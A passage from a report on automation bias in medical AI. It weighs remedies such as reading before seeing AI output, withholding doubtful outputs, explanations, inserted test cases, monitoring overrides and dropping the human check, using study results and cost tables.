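Other comparisons suggest that reading order does little by itself. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists followed altered advice about equally often whether they saw it before or after deciding. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in doctors' overall scores between the two orders. But having clinicians read the case before seeing the AI's advice also gives the hospital a record of their own judgement, and mock jurors blamed a radiologist less for a miss after two-pass reading.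 Participants in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* also said, unprompted, that they would prefer the physician to form a view before seeing the AI's.

### How much time does a first reading take?

Hospitals often buy AI to save time, but having clinicians read each scan fully before they see the AI output can cancel out that saving. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers took an average of 179 seconds per brain scan without AI and 136 seconds with it. The table applies those times to a day of 40 scans and assumes that a second look with the AI output takes 20 seconds.

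| Way of reading | Seconds per scan | Compared with no AI, over 40 scans |
|---|---|---|
| AI output from the start | 136 | 29 minutes saved |
| Full first reading, then the AI output | 199 | 13 minutes lost |
| First reading cut to 138 seconds, then the AI output | 158 | 14 minutes saved |

The hospital can keep half of the time that AI saves only if radiologists spend 23% less time on the first reading, which is the only search that the AI can't influence. Requiring a full first reading would add proportionally more time in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, where the median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3 with AI. The first reading alone would take twice as long as the entire reading with AI.

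Direct measurements of the extra reading time vary. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of lung CT scans in which radiologists read first and then looked at the software's marks. This took an average of 78 seconds longer per case than reading without software, but the confidence interval runs from 58 seconds shorter to 213 seconds longer. The studies in the review date from 2010 to 2022, so some of the software is very old.

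In Everett's trial, doctors who answered first took 92 seconds longer per case than those who saw the AI's analysis first, after the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. The two groups in Fogliato's study took almost the same time, 191 and 189 seconds, perhaps because everyone had to record answers for 33 findings.

Sometimes there is no time saving to lose, because AI makes reading slower. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI raised the median reading time from 107 to 122 seconds for a junior radiologist and from 89 to 103 seconds for a senior one.

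For a random tenth of scans, a hospital could require radiologists to record their own reading before they see the AI's output. Based on the times in the table, this would add about four minutes to a day of 40 scans. It wouldn't protect the other 36 patients, but it would let the hospital estimate how often its radiologists change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's output.

### Withholding doubtful outputs

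Software can also hide an output that is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the clinician, which researchers call selective prediction. In evaluating it, they have mostly assumed that clinicians who receive no output will decide as they would have without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians. Each clinician treated nine simulated patients, based on real ones, who were severely short of breath. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of these, or none. Each disease had its own treatment.

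Clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for every disease. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores and a few of the right ones. The table covers only the diseases for which the software would have withheld its score.

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
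| Treated a disease the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a disease the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing clinicians the AI's scores lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding the scores recovered five of those points. The recovery came entirely from fewer unnecessary treatments. Clinicians failed to treat a disease just as often when the AI withheld its score as when it showed a wrong one. For these patients, a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

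The likely reason is that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the disease was absent. If the AI rates heart failure as likely but withholds its score for pneumonia, a clinician may treat only the heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making everyone in the group confirm that a withheld score could mean the disease was present or absent. Another explanation they suggest is that clinicians give more weight to diseases with visible scores because these come to mind more easily.

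Among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, the rate of failing to treat a disease was 13 percentage points higher when the AI withheld its score than when they worked without AI. Among those who had used one, it was only two points higher. Experience with these tools may therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The patients without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later mistakes. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, which gave the software an advantage. A real product can hide only its low-confidence outputs, so clinicians would still see its high-confidence mistakes.

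Withholding an output also leaves the case to a clinician who may find it just as hard. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI chose the best treatment for complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, only 47% of the time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) raises the concern that less expert users may become less receptive to an AI's guidance if the AI sometimes withholds it.

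A clearer message might reduce the missed treatments. "Pneumonia not assessed: please check" is harder to mistake for an all-clear than "the model defers to you". Hiding all of a patient's scores when one is doubtful would remove the misleading contrast, but clinicians would also lose the useful scores.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation should help a clinician notice when the AI has reached its answer for a bad reason. Jabbour's group tested this earlier in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 clinicians and the same three diseases. Some clinicians saw predictions from software that was deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. Half of them also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction.

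Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A heat map can reveal that the software relied on the wrong part of an X-ray, but a clinician has to notice this and decide that it matters.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of explanation on ten Italian clinicians. Each clinician reviewed ten real patients with COVID-19, for whom software had predicted either hospital admission or care at home. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the 100 predictions, although half were wrong, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

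That doesn't show that the explanations misled them, because nobody judged the cases without explanations or gave an answer before seeing the prediction. The five correct predictions always came first, which may have built trust. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, but sensible doctors could disagree about whether to admit a borderline patient.

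The clinicians preferred SHAP, a method that lists how strongly each fact about the patient pushed the prediction towards admission or home. Two clinicians who thought aloud averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and over 30 seconds on each one that used a decision tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the harder explanation may encourage critical thinking, but warn that the easier one may encourage over-reliance. A hospital that chooses the explanation its clinicians prefer could therefore increase over-reliance.

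Newer experiments with language models are more encouraging. Explanations helped physicians correct a model's errors in radiology cases, and accuracy ratings raised the scores of physicians who received some flawed recommendations from ChatGPT. Written reasons may be easier to check than a heat map because a doctor can compare each reason with the patient's record.

People may also pay less attention to a confidence score than to a warning next to it. The software in Fogliato's study displayed a score for every finding and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Vets who saw the output from the start reported 48% of findings that scored 60–65%, but only 20% of those that scored 55–59%. The scores were nearly the same, so the triangle probably influenced the vets.

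The triangle doesn't explain the whole gap. Vets who answered before seeing it reported 40% of the higher-scoring findings and 25% of the lower-scoring ones, which suggests that the higher-scoring findings were also easier to see. Still, a hospital that wants clinicians to use the scores might do better without a symbol that reduces them to a yes or no.

### Practising with failures

Clinicians rarely see reliable software fail, but training can expose them to failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants whose aid had sometimes failed during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than the other participants did, but still not thoroughly enough.

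This fits the flight simulator results, where students made fewer errors after learning about automation bias but still made some. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent the bias. It seems right that they can't eliminate it, but reducing it could still be worth a few hours of training. The training should probably use the software's real mistakes, since a radiologist who has seen ten tumours the software missed behind the heart knows to look there.

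People can also do the task by hand from time to time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used the flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. Participants noticed few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then took over the automated gauges for ten minutes, and after the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures than people who had never taken over.

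A radiology department could copy this by having each radiologist read without AI for one session a week. That might also protect the skills that the Polish colonoscopy doctors seem to have lost. But patients whose scans are read in that session would lose the AI's help. In the aneurysm study, readers found 88% of aneurysms without AI and 97% with it. The radiologist should therefore look at the AI output before signing the report.

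These experiments used simulated machinery and lasted hours at most. A radiologist may need to repeat the practice for years, and nobody can infer how often from a ten-minute break in a simulator.

### Hiding known cases in the worklist

Airports test security screeners during their ordinary work with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software shows screeners that the threat was fictional when they report it, and alerts them immediately when they miss it. Screeners therefore see more threats, and managers can estimate how many they miss.

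A laboratory version of luggage screening suggests why this might work. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. Short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback did help, and some of the benefit lasted when targets became rare again. The practice made people more willing to report a target, which also brings more false alarms.

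In the earlier screening example, a radiologist who read 100 AI-cleared mammograms a day would see one cancer in every 1,500. Suppose that every two working days the hospital added one mammogram with a known cancer that the software had missed. The radiologist would then see a cancer about once in every 176 mammograms, and the reading workload would rise by half a per cent. After a year, the hospital would have about 110 test results, enough to estimate the radiologist's detection rate to within about nine percentage points.

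Feedback may matter more than adding cancers to the workload, since radiologists in a study by Evans and colleagues still missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had inserted. The study wasn't intended to reduce misses, but it shows that a hospital can insert old mammograms without radiologists recognising them.

Staff could mistake a test case for a real patient, so the hospital would have to intercept each test report before anyone booked a biopsy or wrote to a patient. It would also need the radiologists' agreement and a steady supply of cancer cases the software had missed. If managers punished radiologists for poor results, the radiologists would have a reason to recall more healthy women to avoid failing a test.

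### Monitoring how often clinicians overrule the AI

Inserted cases cost money, but many hospitals could use their existing records to count how often clinicians edit or reject AI outputs. If a doctor accepts 500 drafted messages in a row without changing a word, a manager has reason to ask how the doctor checks them. A sudden rise in rejections across a department could also be an early sign that the software has stopped working properly.

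The number of times clinicians override AI outputs is a poor measure of how carefully they review them, because they should rarely overrule accurate software. Frequent overrides don't prove independent thinking either. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of computer alerts about drug safety, often for good reasons. If managers set a target for overrides, clinicians could meet it by rejecting correct outputs.

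To judge an override, a hospital has to know whether the clinician or the AI was right, but the answers usually recorded as correct may be wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how often people accepted wrong AI labels on 50 knee X-rays. The rate was 15.6% when judged by the original answers, 11.4% after excluding 23 ambiguous X-rays, and 7.8% when the remaining 27 were judged by an independent radiologist reference standard.

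Half of the apparent over-reliance came from difficult cases and unreliable answers. In every remaining case, the person had accepted the AI's failure to detect disease, which is the mistake that matters most. Better records would direct attention to that mistake and show that many people had not over-relied on the AI.

### Allowing more time

Shorter worklists address the cause of missed errors clinicians complain about most, and some experiments support this change. People in the flight simulator caught almost every failure when they had nothing else to do, and Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight under a time limit.

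However, more time may not be enough. People searching for rare targets tend to stop early even when they could continue, and many doctors in Qazi's study followed wrong advice even though they had about 12 minutes per case. In Bergomi's study, one of the clinicians who thought aloud spent longer looking at the patients whose predictions were wrong, but still agreed with 90% of all predictions.

Slower review also takes more staff time. If the radiologist with 240 chest X-rays spent two minutes on each instead of one, the hospital would need another four hours of a radiologist's work. That could be worthwhile, but the hospital would probably catch more errors by spending the time where checking is most likely to succeed. In the German screening study, radiologists using AI found about ten times as many cancers after an alert made them look again as they did in mammograms tagged normal.

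### When should a hospital drop the human check?

A hospital could stop requiring a check that catches almost nothing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the argument that a human reviewer adds only noise when the AI consistently performs better than the reviewer.

In the Guangzhou lung pathology trial, for example, the AI was right in 97.7% of readings, but the pathologists who used it were right in only 91.7%. On those figures, patients would have received more accurate diagnoses from the AI alone. However, the AI's developers ran the trial on one hospital's cases, so the AI might do worse elsewhere.

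Dropping the check would also be more honest in some cases. If a radiologist has no realistic chance of finding an error, their signature falsely reassures patients and gives the hospital someone to blame. The German screening programme would have found almost as many cancers if radiologists had not read the mammograms the AI tagged as normal.

But that small difference affects women, and the check may matter more with other software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI with a radiologist as the first of two readers. The final decision was correct in 80.8% of cases with AI first and 85.0% with a radiologist first. Replacing the first radiologist with this software would have harmed patients by finding a smaller share of cancers and recalling more women, an estimated 208 per 1,000 instead of 168 at the normal rate of cancer.

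A hospital that drops the check also loses a way to notice if the software gets worse. Reading a random one in 20 of those German mammograms would take about 84 hours and find roughly one cancer. That might reveal a disastrous failure, but not a doubling of the software's misses. It takes less work to run a fixed set of mammograms with known cancers through the software every week and after every update or change of scanner.

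A hospital has the strongest case for dropping a check when it has measured how often the check catches errors and how often clinicians overturn correct outputs, and when it can test the software in another way. A low override rate isn't enough evidence, since it could mean either that the software is excellent or that clinicians aren't checking its outputs.

### The evidence and the costs

In the table, "laboratory" includes experiments in which clinicians judged simulated or old cases.

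| Change | Evidence | Apparent effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before seeing the AI output | Laboratory, with clinicians | Little or no improvement | Can use up the whole time saving; clinicians may ignore correct output |
| Withholding doubtful outputs | Laboratory, with clinicians | Fewer unnecessary treatments than with wrong output | As many missed treatments; hard cases return to the clinician |
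| Explanations | Laboratory, with clinicians | Little benefit from heat maps; more from written reasons | Reading time; may make wrong output more persuasive |
| Accuracy ratings | Laboratory, with physicians | Higher scores when some advice was wrong | Someone has to estimate the accuracy reliably |
| Reminders of accountability at disagreement | Laboratory, with physicians | More correct diagnoses, perhaps through deference | No help when clinician and AI make the same mistake |
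| Training with failures | Laboratory, without clinicians | More checking, but still too little | Training time and a collection of real errors |
| Returning the task to people at intervals | Laboratory, without clinicians | More failures noticed afterwards | Lost time, and lost AI help unless the output follows |
| Inserting known test cases | Laboratory; routine practice in airports | Fewer missed targets after practice with feedback | More false alarms; test cases must not reach patient records |
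| Monitoring overrides | Indirect | May reveal careless approval or faulty software | Misleading without reliable answers; invites gaming |
| Shorter worklists | Laboratory, partly with clinicians | Less weight on AI output without a time limit | More staff or fewer patients |
| Dropping the human check | Recalculated results from ordinary screening | Almost the same number of cancers found in one programme | No one catches the remaining errors; the software needs separate testing |
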